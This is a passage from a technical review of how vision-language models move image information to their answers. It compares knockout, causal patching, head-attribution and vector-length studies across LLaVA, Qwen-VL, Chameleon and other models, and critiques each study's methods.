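Yin and colleagues propose a different role for the deeper layers, in which image tokens exchange information mainly with one another. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they measured the damage from blocking attention among image tokens, $E_{vv}$, and from blocking the flow from image to question, $E_{vt}$. The log ratio, $\log(E_{vv}/E_{vt})$, was about −0.5 in the shallow layers and approached 1.2 in the deeper ones. If the logarithm is natural, blocking attention among image tokens did roughly three times as much damage in the deeper layers as blocking the flow to the question. But the ratio can be large even when both effects are tiny, and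 Yin and colleagues acknowledge that disrupting the exchange among image tokens in those layers barely changes the predictions.

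## Two routes from image to answer: direct and through the question

Knockout studies give mixed evidence on how the colour of the man's shirt reaches the last position. Results from Neo and colleagues support a direct route, in which the last position reads the colour from the image tokens. Results from Zhang and colleagues support a text-mediated route, in which the question tokens take in the colour first and the last position reads it from them.

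In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Salazar, Frank and colleagues argue that models have both routes and that the task largely determines which one they use. They also argue that knockout alone can't show which route a model is using.

### What a model needs and what it uses

Suppose "yellow" reaches the last position by both routes. If a researcher blocks the direct route, the answer stays the same because the question tokens still supply the colour. The model may still have used the direct route before it was blocked. Knockout tests whether a connection is necessary, so a small effect may only mean that the model has a backup. Text-only language models have backups too, though these usually make up for only part of the loss.

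Causal patching leaves every connection open and puts different information on each route. It uses two inputs with the same question but different pictures and different correct answers, such as a picture of a yellow shirt and one of a blue shirt. The researcher runs the model on the blue shirt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the yellow shirt and replaces the states of one group of positions at layer $\ell$ with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "blue", the later layers took the colour from those positions.

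Salazar and colleagues measure the change with a restoration score. It compares the probability of "blue" in three runs: $p_{\text{yellow}}$ in the ordinary run on the yellow shirt, $p_{\text{blue}}$ in the ordinary run on the blue shirt, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ in the patched run on the yellow shirt:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{yellow}}}{p_{\text{blue}} - p_{\text{yellow}}}.$$

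Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.02 for the yellow shirt and 0.92 for the blue one. If patching the image tokens at layer 20 raises the first probability to 0.65, the score is (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70. If patching the question tokens at the same layer raises it only to 0.04, the score is 0.02. These scores would mean that the answer still depends on the image tokens at layer 20. Salazar and colleagues use only pairs in which the model answers both inputs correctly, and they limit the score to between 0 and 1.

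Patching scores in the later layers are more informative about which route the model uses. In the first layers, image information has not yet reached the question tokens, so patching the image tokens affects both routes, and a high score does not distinguish them. On the direct route, patching the image tokens keeps working until late in the model, and patching the question tokens never works. On the text-mediated route, patching the question tokens becomes effective as patching the image tokens loses its effect.

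### Naming objects, relating them and locating them

Salazar and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-VL-4B. It had to name an object (recognition), say where one object was in relation to another (relations), or say where an object was in the picture (localisation). They used pairs of photographs and pairs of drawings of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. The drawings in each pair differed only in the shape or only in its position. For left-right questions about photographs, they paired each picture with its mirror image. For recognition, they paired different photographs and reused the questions from Neo and colleagues, most often "What is the person holding?"

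In one test, researchers patched all the question tokens at every layer so that they supported one answer while the image tokens supported the other.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows question tokens | Answer follows image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | drawings | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognition | photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | drawings | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
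| Relations | photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | drawings | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localisation | photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same division between recognition and relations. Patching the question tokens had no effect on recognition at any layer, whereas for relations the information that determined the answer moved from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the last position.

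Listing the possible answers in the prompt can change the route for recognition. This hardly changed accuracy, but patching the question tokens in the middle layers then had a substantial effect on recognition. Relations and localisation kept their usual routes. Paraphrasing the questions did not change the routes. The 8B and 32B Qwen3-VL models showed the same division between tasks as the 4B model.

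Salazar and colleagues suggest that localisation takes the text-mediated route in photographs because the model first has to find the named object among others. A drawing with a single shape requires no search. Listing possible answers might also favour the text-mediated route, since it gives the model words to match against the picture. The search explanation is incomplete, because "What is the person holding?" also names something to find, yet the model answered it by the direct route. Adding distracting shapes to the localisation drawings would test the search explanation.

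Colour questions give a compatible result in larger models. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on altered pictures, such as one of a blue banana. At one layer, they replaced hidden states with those from the ordinary version of the picture. Replacing them at the image tokens changed between 51 and 84 of 100 answers from the visible colour to the usual one, while replacing them at the text tokens changed at most two.

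The colour was therefore still in the image tokens at that layer. But the question tokens could have received it in a later layer, so the result is consistent with the direct route but doesn't establish it. The patch also pushed each answer towards the colour a language model would predict without a picture, which is probably easier than pushing it the other way.

### The unused route still works

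Salazar and colleagues tested whether the question tokens alone hold enough visual information to answer the question. They replaced the picture with random noise and, at every layer, patched in the question tokens from a run with the real picture. Of the questions Qwen3-VL-4B had originally answered correctly, it still got 81.9% right for recognition in photographs, 94.9% for relations, 95.8% for localisation and 100% for all three kinds of drawing. The question tokens therefore carry a usable copy of the object's identity, even in the task where the model normally reads it from the image tokens.

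These figures come from a lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if it ranks first among the permitted words. In the localisation drawings, accuracy was 100% because the correct direction ranked above the other three. The restoration score was only 0.08, however, since the model's top choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases.

The visual information in the question tokens probably depends on what the prompt asks for. Kaduri and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B a picture with a request to describe it, kept only the prompt's text tokens, and then asked yes/no questions about the picture. Average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 84.8% with the full image. The model did fairly well on the type of scene (73.5%) but no better than guessing on colour (46.7%). After a general request, the text tokens seem to hold a rough summary of the image, though they can hold finer details when the prompt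 asks a specific question that needs them.

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts at all layers. The table gives the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task and pictures | Image to last position | Image to question | Question to last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
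| Relations, photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

From the first column alone, one might conclude that the direct route does nothing. Patching shows that recognition normally depends on it.

Salazar and colleagues describe text mediation as the fallback, but their figures suggest that the model can also fall back on the direct route. In the relations drawings, answers followed the question tokens in 98% of pairs, yet accuracy was still 89.5% when those tokens had no access to the image, compared with 25% without a picture. The model compensated less well in photographs, where accuracy on relations fell from 85.1% to 50.2%, compared with 26.4% without a picture.

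### How far this settles the conflict

Differences in task explain much of the disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked models to name objects, a task for which Salazar and colleagues also find a direct route. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions offered two options or asked about positions, and the newer experiments find that both make the text-mediated route more likely.

The explanation works less well for the older LLaVA models that both earlier studies used. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching again indicated that recognition was direct, but blocking the question tokens' access to the image lowered recognition in drawings from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture. The same block did not lower recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B.

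This could be because paired patching detects only information that differs between the two pictures. If the question tokens take in something that both pictures share, such as a sign that there is a picture to answer from, swapping their states has no effect, but knockout removes that information. Alternatively, the block may disrupt attention in LLaVA-1.5, as the *VisiPruner* experiments suggested for its early layers. In either case, the model needs more than the route that carries the shape.

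A similar dependence may have contributed to the collapse of InternVL2-76B's descriptions, which scored an F1 of 0 when Kaduri and colleagues blocked the prompt text from the image. Their block was also broader than that of Salazar and colleagues, who left the last position open when they blocked the question. By Kaduri and colleagues' definitions, the prompt text covers everything between the image and the answer, including the last position. The model therefore had to generate the first word of its description at a position with no access to the image, and it produced an apology.

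Their scoring would also have hidden a refusal, because the model could prefer "sorry" to every object name and still count as correct if the right name ranked above the others on the list. A description isn't scored against a list, so a refusal would not be hidden. Repeating the description experiment with the last position left open would show how much of the collapse came from that first word.

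Another gap is that Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the special tokens, which mark where turns and speakers begin and end. Some of these tokens come after the question and can attend to both the image and the question. Salazar and colleagues point out that visual information may pass through them, which could explain why blocking the question from the last position has so little effect. Their "direct" route may therefore include a stop at a formatting token. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports such a pattern for a question about the main object in a picture, where the information went to the last position and the tokens marking the speaker's role, but not to the question's words.

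The results therefore suggest that at least Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 use both routes, to degrees that vary with the task. They don't show that every step of the direct route bypasses text positions, or that LLaVA-1.5 can answer without the text-mediated route.

### Information in the image and question tokens

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, approached the transfer by measuring how well the two groups of tokens predict the answer at each layer. They averaged the hidden states of the image tokens into one vector, $X_V$, and those of the question tokens into another, $X_L$. The target $Y$ is the model's score for the correct answer. Mutual information, $I$, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the method divides it into four parts:

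$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.$$

- Redundant information, $R$, is available from either vector.
- Vision-unique information, $U_V$, is available only from the image vector.
- Language-unique information, $U_L$, is available only from the question vector.
- Synergy, $S$, is available only from the two together.

Wu and colleagues applied this to six types of GQA question in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. Vision-unique information was usually highest at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Language-unique information began to rise sharply around layers 18 to 20 of 32 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. They conclude that the models translate visual evidence into language representations instead of combining the two at the moment of decision.

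The abstract gives synergy as below 2%, but it ranged from about 2.5% to 11% of the final total for LLaVA-1.5 in the paper's table. The absolute values are also implausible. Totals of about 20 bits are common, and under the paper's formula for a single pair of variables, 20 bits would require a correlation within a trillionth of 1. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and put more weight on the trends.

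The trends also need careful interpretation. Averaging all the image tokens dilutes an object that occupies only a dozen of them, so $U_V$ could be low even if those few tokens contain the answer. "Language-unique" describes where information is located regardless of its source, so it can include the colour of the shirt from the image as well as clues from the question's wording.

Wu and colleagues' knockout experiment casts doubt on how much of the language-unique information came from the picture. They blocked the question tokens from the image at every layer of LLaVA-1.6. If language-unique information consisted mainly of transferred visual content, it should have fallen steeply, but it rose by 4% to 10% in three tasks and fell by at most 3.3% in the others. They interpret the increases as compensation, but blocked question tokens cannot gain information about the picture unless an unblocked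 formatting token passes it on. The turning point near layer 19 does match the layers where the image becomes less important in other LLaVA studies, but the decomposition is much weaker evidence for the text-mediated route than patching is.

### Longer answers

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, studied when models return to the image while writing a longer answer. Their main task combines a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. The model names the fruit in a fixed sentence, then answers the puzzle.

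Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name and dropped when the model wrote the number. The order of the peaks reversed when the instructions put the puzzle first. When a model answered two questions about a chart, its attention to the image peaked twice.

Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image at chosen words. "Lazy" blocking stops only the position that produces the current word from attending to the image. "Total" blocking stops every position after the image from attending to it, so earlier text tokens can't pass visual information on. The table shows how often the models named the correct fruit, in per cent.

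| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

In both 7B models, total blocking lowered the score by about 18 points more than lazy blocking did. Some information about the fruit must therefore have reached the name through other text positions, as well as directly from the image. The smaller models don't show this difference. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B did better under total blocking, apparently because lazy blocking made it more likely to answer that there was no fruit or to insert a noun from the puzzle.

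Accuracy under total blocking also overstates how much information the models had about the fruit. LLaVA-OneVision 7B often guessed apple or banana. The Qwen models sometimes named the fruit correctly a few words later, when the image was no longer blocked, and the scoring counted this as correct.

Lazy blocking did far more damage here than blocking the direct route did in the recognition tests by Salazar and colleagues. One likely reason is that these models could write anything, while Qwen3-VL-4B only had to rank the right name above the others on a list. The models and instructions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of answer length.

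In another task, a caption contradicted the picture about where something was, and the model had to report both locations. Gupta and colleagues increased attention to the image at the word in the answer that gave the location shown in the picture, and to the caption at the word that gave the location stated in the caption. This raised the share of cases in which LLaVA-OneVision 7B got both right from 21.3% to 49.8%. Increasing attention to the image throughout the answer lowered the share to 8.6%.

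The improvement shows that reading the image at the right word can help with spatial relations, which Salazar and colleagues found to be text-mediated. But extra attention to the image also leaves less attention for the contradictory caption, which alone could improve the answer. For such tasks, Salazar and colleagues suggest strengthening the connection from image to question. Comparing that change with the extra attention to the image, on pictures without a misleading caption, would show whether the direct route accounts for the gain.

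## Which attention heads and positions carry image information

Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image in every head of a layer at once, which cut thousands of connections. Finer experiments remove or restore smaller components. In models such as LLaVA, many heads move image information, mostly in the middle and later layers. Some models trained on images and text from the start instead send much of it through a single token position after the image.

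### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for text-only models in 2022. It works like causal patching with paired pictures, except that one of the two inputs is corrupted so that the model no longer gives the answer. The researcher copies one state from the normal run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues adapted the method to BLIP, an early VLM, and found that the later layers mattered at all tokens.

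Some studies report the rise in probability itself, and others divide it by the total loss to get a ratio like the restoration score. The information a trace follows depends on what the researcher corrupts, because restoring a state can only bring back what the corruption removed.

### Corrupting the picture

The noisy-picture experiment by Li and colleagues is a causal trace of this kind. They asked whether an object was present and tracked the probability of "yes". Besides the feed-forward outputs, they restored attention outputs and whole hidden states at each of 32 layers.

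Among the attention outputs, those at the last position in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect. Across 3,000 questions, the last position's attention to the object's image tokens and name also rose sharply around layer 15. This agrees with the knockout results for object naming, where the last position took information from the object's tokens mostly in the middle-to-late layers.

The hidden states of image tokens mattered most in layers 0 to 10, and those of the last position in layers 18 to 31. Part of this pattern follows from the architecture, because the model computes its answer from the last position's hidden state after the final layer, so restoring that state must bring back the full probability. The more informative finding is that the shift from image tokens to the last position happens between about layers 10 and 18.

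All the questions were about objects in the picture, so the correct answer was always "yes". A restored state could therefore raise the score by conveying that the picture was clear, without identifying the object. Tracing the answer "no" for questions about absent objects would help rule this out.

### Corrupting the question

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of the language model Phi-2 using 9,700 questions that require both a picture and outside knowledge, such as which city a pictured building is in.

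The first experiment added noise to all the image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture. The noise was so disruptive that restoring even ten layers at a time did not recover the answer. The second experiment corrupted only the question, for example by replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture.

In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward outputs that restored the answer were in layers 1 to 4, at the words referring to the picture. In Vicuna, the text-only model behind LLaVA, they were in layers 4 to 7 when the question named the subject in words. Restoring a single layer could be enough in LLaVA, while Vicuna needed a window of five layers. Basu and colleagues conclude that VLMs retrieve stored facts earlier than text-only models. Questions with a second condition, such as a film's director and its year, involved early and middle layers and needed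 a window of at least six.

The comparison with Vicuna is imperfect because LLaVA received the same picture in both runs. Restoring the state at "this building" may only have directed LLaVA back to the picture, leaving later layers to identify the building and recall its city. In Vicuna, the restored state had to supply a particular name or facts associated with it. An earlier effect in LLaVA could therefore mean that the model forms a reference to the picture early rather than recalling the facts early.

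Basu and colleagues also tested their conclusion by editing the weights of one early feed-forward network. This raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly. But edits to middle and later layers also worked to some extent, so a successful edit does not show that the model normally stores the fact at that layer.

### A summary in the last image tokens?

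To find out which image tokens supply these early layers, Basu and colleagues measured attention contributions. Leaving out the layer index, the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ through head $n$ is

$$c_{ij}^{n} = A_{ij}^{n}\, h_j W_V^{n} W_O^{n}.$$

Here $A_{ij}^{n}$ is the attention weight, $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ before the layer, $W_V^{n}$ turns that state into a value, and $W_O^{n}$ maps the value back to the width of the hidden state. They summed these vectors over all heads.

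For all three sets of questions, the largest contributions to the words referring to the picture came in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarise the information relevant to the question, but left that idea for later work. Because of the causal mask, any such summary could not be adapted to the question.

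The language model does not need to build a summary in the last row of image tokens, at least for naming objects. When Neo and colleagues cut those 24 tokens off from the other image tokens, LLaVA-1.5 showed no loss in performance (1.00 relative to the unblocked model), even with the block in all layers.

The experiments cover different tasks, since naming an object on a bed does not require facts about a landmark or a film director. They also do not rule out a summary made before the language model. Image tokens enter the first attention layer straight from the projector, so any summary they already hold must come from the image encoder. Blocking attention inside the language model would leave that summary intact.

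The *VisiPruner* experiments are more relevant to this possibility. Masking the right half of the image token sequence, including the last 36 tokens, in the shallow layers hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's scores on general benchmarks. The last tokens may contribute strongly only because they are closest to the question. Replacing them with average tokens and then asking the factual questions would be a more direct test.

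### Why attention weight is not enough

The formula for $c_{ij}^{n}$ shows why a high attention weight need not mean a large contribution. The weight determines how much of a value the head takes in, but the value may be small or irrelevant to the answer. Suppose one head at the last position gives a shirt patch a weight of 0.9, and its output would add 0.1 to the score for "yellow" at a weight of 1. That head contributes 0.09. A second head with a weight of 0.2, whose output would add 3 at a weight of 1, contributes 0.6.

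Even this calculation covers only the head's direct effect on the answer. Later layers may transform or cancel its output, and another head may supply the same information. To measure how much a model depends on a head, researchers have to change the head and observe the result.

### Scoring heads together

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested heads in ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. Each model had to name the main object in a COCO photograph, and the analysis used 200 photographs whose main object the model named correctly.

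The researchers removed a head's access to the image by replacing its keys and values at the image positions with averages over 100 other images. Text tokens can still attend to those positions, unlike in ordinary knockout, so their attention to the text should not increase much.

Removing one head at a time revealed little. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, and in 80% of cases none of them accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. The researchers therefore switched off a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and fitted a linear model:

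$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n.$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ can read the image and 0 otherwise. The score $\pi$ ranges from 0 with every head off to 1 with every head on, and $\theta_n$ estimates head $n$'s contribution.

This can detect redundant heads. Suppose two heads can each deliver "dog" and either one is enough. Removing one alone from the full model changes nothing. But if each head is independently on in a quarter of the runs, the average score is 0.25 with the first head off and 1 with it on, so the first head gets a coefficient of 0.75.

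On average, the linear model explained between 77% and 92% of the variation in the score, depending on the VLM. Its coefficients describe a model in which most heads have no access to the image, so they may not match each head's role in the intact model. Still, sets of heads chosen by these coefficients reached 80% of the normal score with fewer heads than sets chosen by attention weight or by removing one head at a time.

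Lowering the score below 20% required removing many more heads than were needed to reach 80%, and the difference grew with model size. A limited set of heads can therefore account for most of the score, but other heads can make up for much of the loss when those are removed.

Important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph and others only for certain kinds of object. LLaVA-1.5-7B used similar heads for the same object in photographs, sketches and clip art, and for ten wordings of the request. Under the logit lens, head 5 in layer 20 favoured "dog" for an image of a dog, and "bread" and "cookies" for a doughnut. Other important heads gave mostly unrelated word fragments, so a head can matter even if its output can't be interpreted with the logit lens.

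The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much a head attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended heavily to the image but contributed little, which agrees with *VisiPruner*'s finding that LLaVA-1.5 does not need the early layers to extract details from the image.

### The text positions that receive the information

The researchers then kept only the heads needed for 80% of the score and blocked individual text positions from attending to the image. Only the last position and parts of the marker that opens the assistant's turn mattered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tokenizer splits this marker into five pieces. When only the first, third and last pieces could attend to the image, the reduced model kept 97.7% of its score. The figure was between 82% and 99% in the other models. The words of the question received no significant image information.

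The 97.7% is relative to a model that had already lost up to a fifth of its score, so it could be as little as roughly 78% of the original score. Heads that send information to the question's words could also be among those left out. Even so, the result supports Salazar and colleagues' suggestion that visual information may pass through formatting tokens.

It also bears on why LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to recognise drawings when Salazar and colleagues blocked the question tokens from the image. Averaging the keys and values preserves any general sign that a picture is present and disturbs attention less than blocking did. With this intervention, the model no longer seemed to need the question tokens to use the image. This supports the view that ordinary knockout removes more than the object's identity, though the two experiments also used different pictures and scoring.

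The same regression, applied to image tokens, found that the answer came from a small subset of the object's tokens and a few background tokens. Attention was more informative here. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's attention weight had a correlation of 0.70 with its regression coefficient, but the researchers had weighted the attention by the importance of each head and text position. Attention helps identify useful image tokens once one knows which heads matter, although some tokens with high attention are attention sinks.

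### One position after the image

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found a much more concentrated pattern in Chameleon and Emu3. They call these models "native" because the models learned from both images and text from the start, without a pretrained language model or a CLIP-like encoder, and can generate both. They compared the two with four adapted models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In all six, an end-of-image token marks where the image ends and the text begins.

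Serra and colleagues blocked the later text from attending to the end-of-image token in one test and to the image tokens before it in another. In the second test, the end-of-image token could still attend to the image tokens and pass information on to the text. The table gives scores for visual question answering (VQAv2) and image captioning (COCO).

| Model | VQAv2, normal | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked | COCO, normal | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
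|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking this one token did more damage than blocking all the image tokens. In the 34-billion-parameter version, blocking it cut the caption score from 0.47 to 0.01. Serra and colleagues describe Emu3 as depending on this token too, but its VQAv2 score fell more when they blocked the image tokens. Emu3 evidently also uses other paths, at least when answering questions.

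The adapted models hardly needed the end-of-image token. However, their scores of zero on VQAv2 probably overstate how much they depend on attention to the image tokens. Many VQAv2 questions have yes/no answers, so a model that guessed should score above zero. Blocking attention to the image tokens may have stopped LLaVA-OneVision and Janus from giving a usable answer at all.

Serra and colleagues ran each model on pictures of two different animals and copied the end-of-image token's hidden state from one run into the other. This changed which animal the model favoured in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. In the two native models, the token therefore encodes the animal's identity, not just the presence of a picture.

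In the middle and final layers of Chameleon 7B, the last image token received at least 66% of the text's attention to the image, yet its hidden state contained almost no information about the animal's class. Blocking this token lowered the caption score to 0.32, while blocking the end-of-image token lowered it to 0.04.

Serra and colleagues propose three causes for this bottleneck: training from scratch on both kinds of data, learning to generate images, and using an image tokenizer that captures local detail more than meaning. Learning to generate images is not enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U do so without developing the bottleneck. The other two occur together in both native models, so comparing the models cannot separate their effects.

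The native models' architecture does not require them to rely on a single token. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned them on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token masked, the models learned to use other positions, and blocking the token afterwards did much less damage. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data still depended on it.

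## How much the language model changes image tokens

Every layer of the language model updates the image tokens, besides letting text positions read them. LLaVA-1.5 can learn to do without most of these updates on many tasks. But several other models answer better when researchers copy image tokens from later layers into earlier ones, which suggests that the updates improve the tokens but happen too late.

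### Why a long vector turns slowly

In most current language models, the attention and feed-forward steps each work on a rescaled copy of the hidden state and add their output to the original:

$$h' = h + F(\text{Norm}(h)).$$

Norm brings every vector to a standard length before $F$ processes it. A hidden state that is forty times as long therefore doesn't receive an update forty times as large, and an update of fixed size barely changes its direction. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, express this as an angle. If the update has length $C$ and makes an angle $\phi$ with $h$, the hidden state turns by $\theta$, where

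$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}.$$

For an update of length 1 at a right angle to $h$, this reduces to $\tan\theta = 1/\lVert h\rVert$. The table applies this formula to the average input lengths that Li and colleagues measured in four models.

| Model | Image token length | Text token length | Turn of image token | Turn of text token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 1.4° | 43° |
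| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 1.0° | 49° |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 12° | 50° |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 12° | 51° |

In LLaVA-1.5, it would take 37 such updates, all in the same direction, to turn an image token of average length as far as one update turns a word. Image token lengths vary widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 46.

Greater length makes an image token change more slowly, but it doesn't strengthen the content that the token passes to tokens that attend to it. Attention computes keys and values from a rescaled copy of each token, so doubling a token's length changes neither.

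The formula predicts different rates of change only if image and text tokens receive updates of similar size. To check the prediction, Li and colleagues compared each token's direction in consecutive layers. Image tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens, and the difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL than in the models with shorter image tokens. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) had also found that image and text tokens change differently inside language models.

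Ovis 2.5 is an exception. Its image and text tokens turned at nearly the same rate, even though it builds image tokens from a visual vocabulary whose entries have an average length of 64, compared with 1.38 for text. Either its image tokens receive much larger updates, or they are shorter than the vocabulary entries, which would happen if each token averaged several entries pointing in different directions.

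When an image token is not very close to any word, even a small change in its direction can change which words are nearest. In LLaVA-1.5, the nearest-embedding lookup finds the right label for more object tokens after the first seven layers than at the input.

### Whether models benefit from long image tokens

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of vector length by multiplying the projector's outputs by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The early layers then changed image tokens about as much as text tokens, but the model understood images less well. They conclude that the projector makes image token vectors long so that they pass through the early layers largely unchanged, because those layers do little to improve them.

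Multiplying LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by 0.01 gives them an average length of about 0.4, less than half that of its text tokens, so the model received vectors unlike any it had seen in training. The drop therefore shows only that the trained model depends on long image tokens. It doesn't show that a model trained with short ones would do worse.

Li and colleagues trained models that followed the LLaVA-1.5 design, but they added a layer after the projector that initially shortened the image token vectors to the average length of text embeddings. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the layer raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered two of the image scores at first, and its small scale factors shrank the training signal that reached the projector. After Li and colleagues corrected for this, scores on five image benchmarks were 0.2 to 2.4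 points higher than without the layer.

The largest gain with Llama was on MMLU, a text-only test, where the score rose from 45.2 to 53.2. Shorter image tokens can't directly improve scores on a test without images, so the added layer must also have affected how training changed the language model's own weights. This effect, rather than more active early layers, may explain part of the improvement in image scores.

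Training also seems to leave image tokens near their starting length. Judging by the added layer's scale factors, tokens that started at a length of about 55 were at about 53 after the first training stage, and tokens that started at about 1.1 were at about 2.3. In the released LLaVA-1.5, the encoder's outputs already have an average length of 29 before the projector. Image tokens may therefore be long mostly because the encoder's outputs are long.

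### Training a model without the updates

Fan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B without parts of the processing at image positions. One version had no attention output at image positions, though text could still attend to them. Another had no feed-forward output there. In the remaining versions, image tokens entered the language model only at a later layer.

| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
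|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention at image positions | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward at image positions | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Entry at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| Entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

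The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the version without attention output and the version without feed-forward output, but its text and captions match the order given here.

Removing attention among image tokens lowered scores almost only on referring-expression tasks, in which the model draws a box around an object that a phrase describes. Scores on general questions stayed the same, probably because the encoder had already mixed information between patches. Referring-expression scores may have fallen because LLaVA's language model gets token order only through attention. Without it, an image token's hidden state can't gain information about its place in the sequence, and the shuffling experiments showed that models need this order to give an object's location.

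Having image tokens enter at a later layer improved results slightly up to about layer 5, again mostly in locating objects, but results were slightly worse by layer 10. Fan and colleagues suggest that the early layers disturb spatial information. But the average score rose by only 0.6 points, and they report no repeated training runs, so the gain may be due to chance.

Because these models could adapt, their scores show what a model can learn to do without, rather than what the original model doesn't use. In the *VisiPruner* experiments, for example, masking every image token in layer 1 lowered the original model's scores by several points, but the retrained model, in which image tokens enter at layer 5, does well without them in the earlier layers. There is much less evidence on the original model. When Fan and colleagues skipped the second layer's feed-forward network at all image positions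 except attention sinks, apparently without retraining, the average score was 52.8.

About the same share of image tokens matched an object's name on entry, whether they entered at layer 0 or layer 10, so the projector did not make up for the skipped layers by producing more word-like tokens. In the late-entry models, the share then rose more gradually over the following layers.

### Copying later states into earlier layers

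Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found signs that later updates do improve image tokens. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version, such as counting objects in a picture or words in a list. Most models did better with text. Qwen2-VL solved 99.2% of arithmetic problems written as text but 67.6% of those shown as images.

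To locate the difference, they identified the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that each version relied on, then swapped these components between the two versions. Swapping those at the question tokens or the last position reduced performance only slightly, but swapping those at the image tokens and the corresponding text reduced it to the level obtained with random components. Image tokens became more similar to the corresponding text only slowly from layer to layer.

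Text positions take in most of what they need from the image by the middle layers. This suggests that anything late layers add to image tokens comes too late for the text positions to make much use of it.

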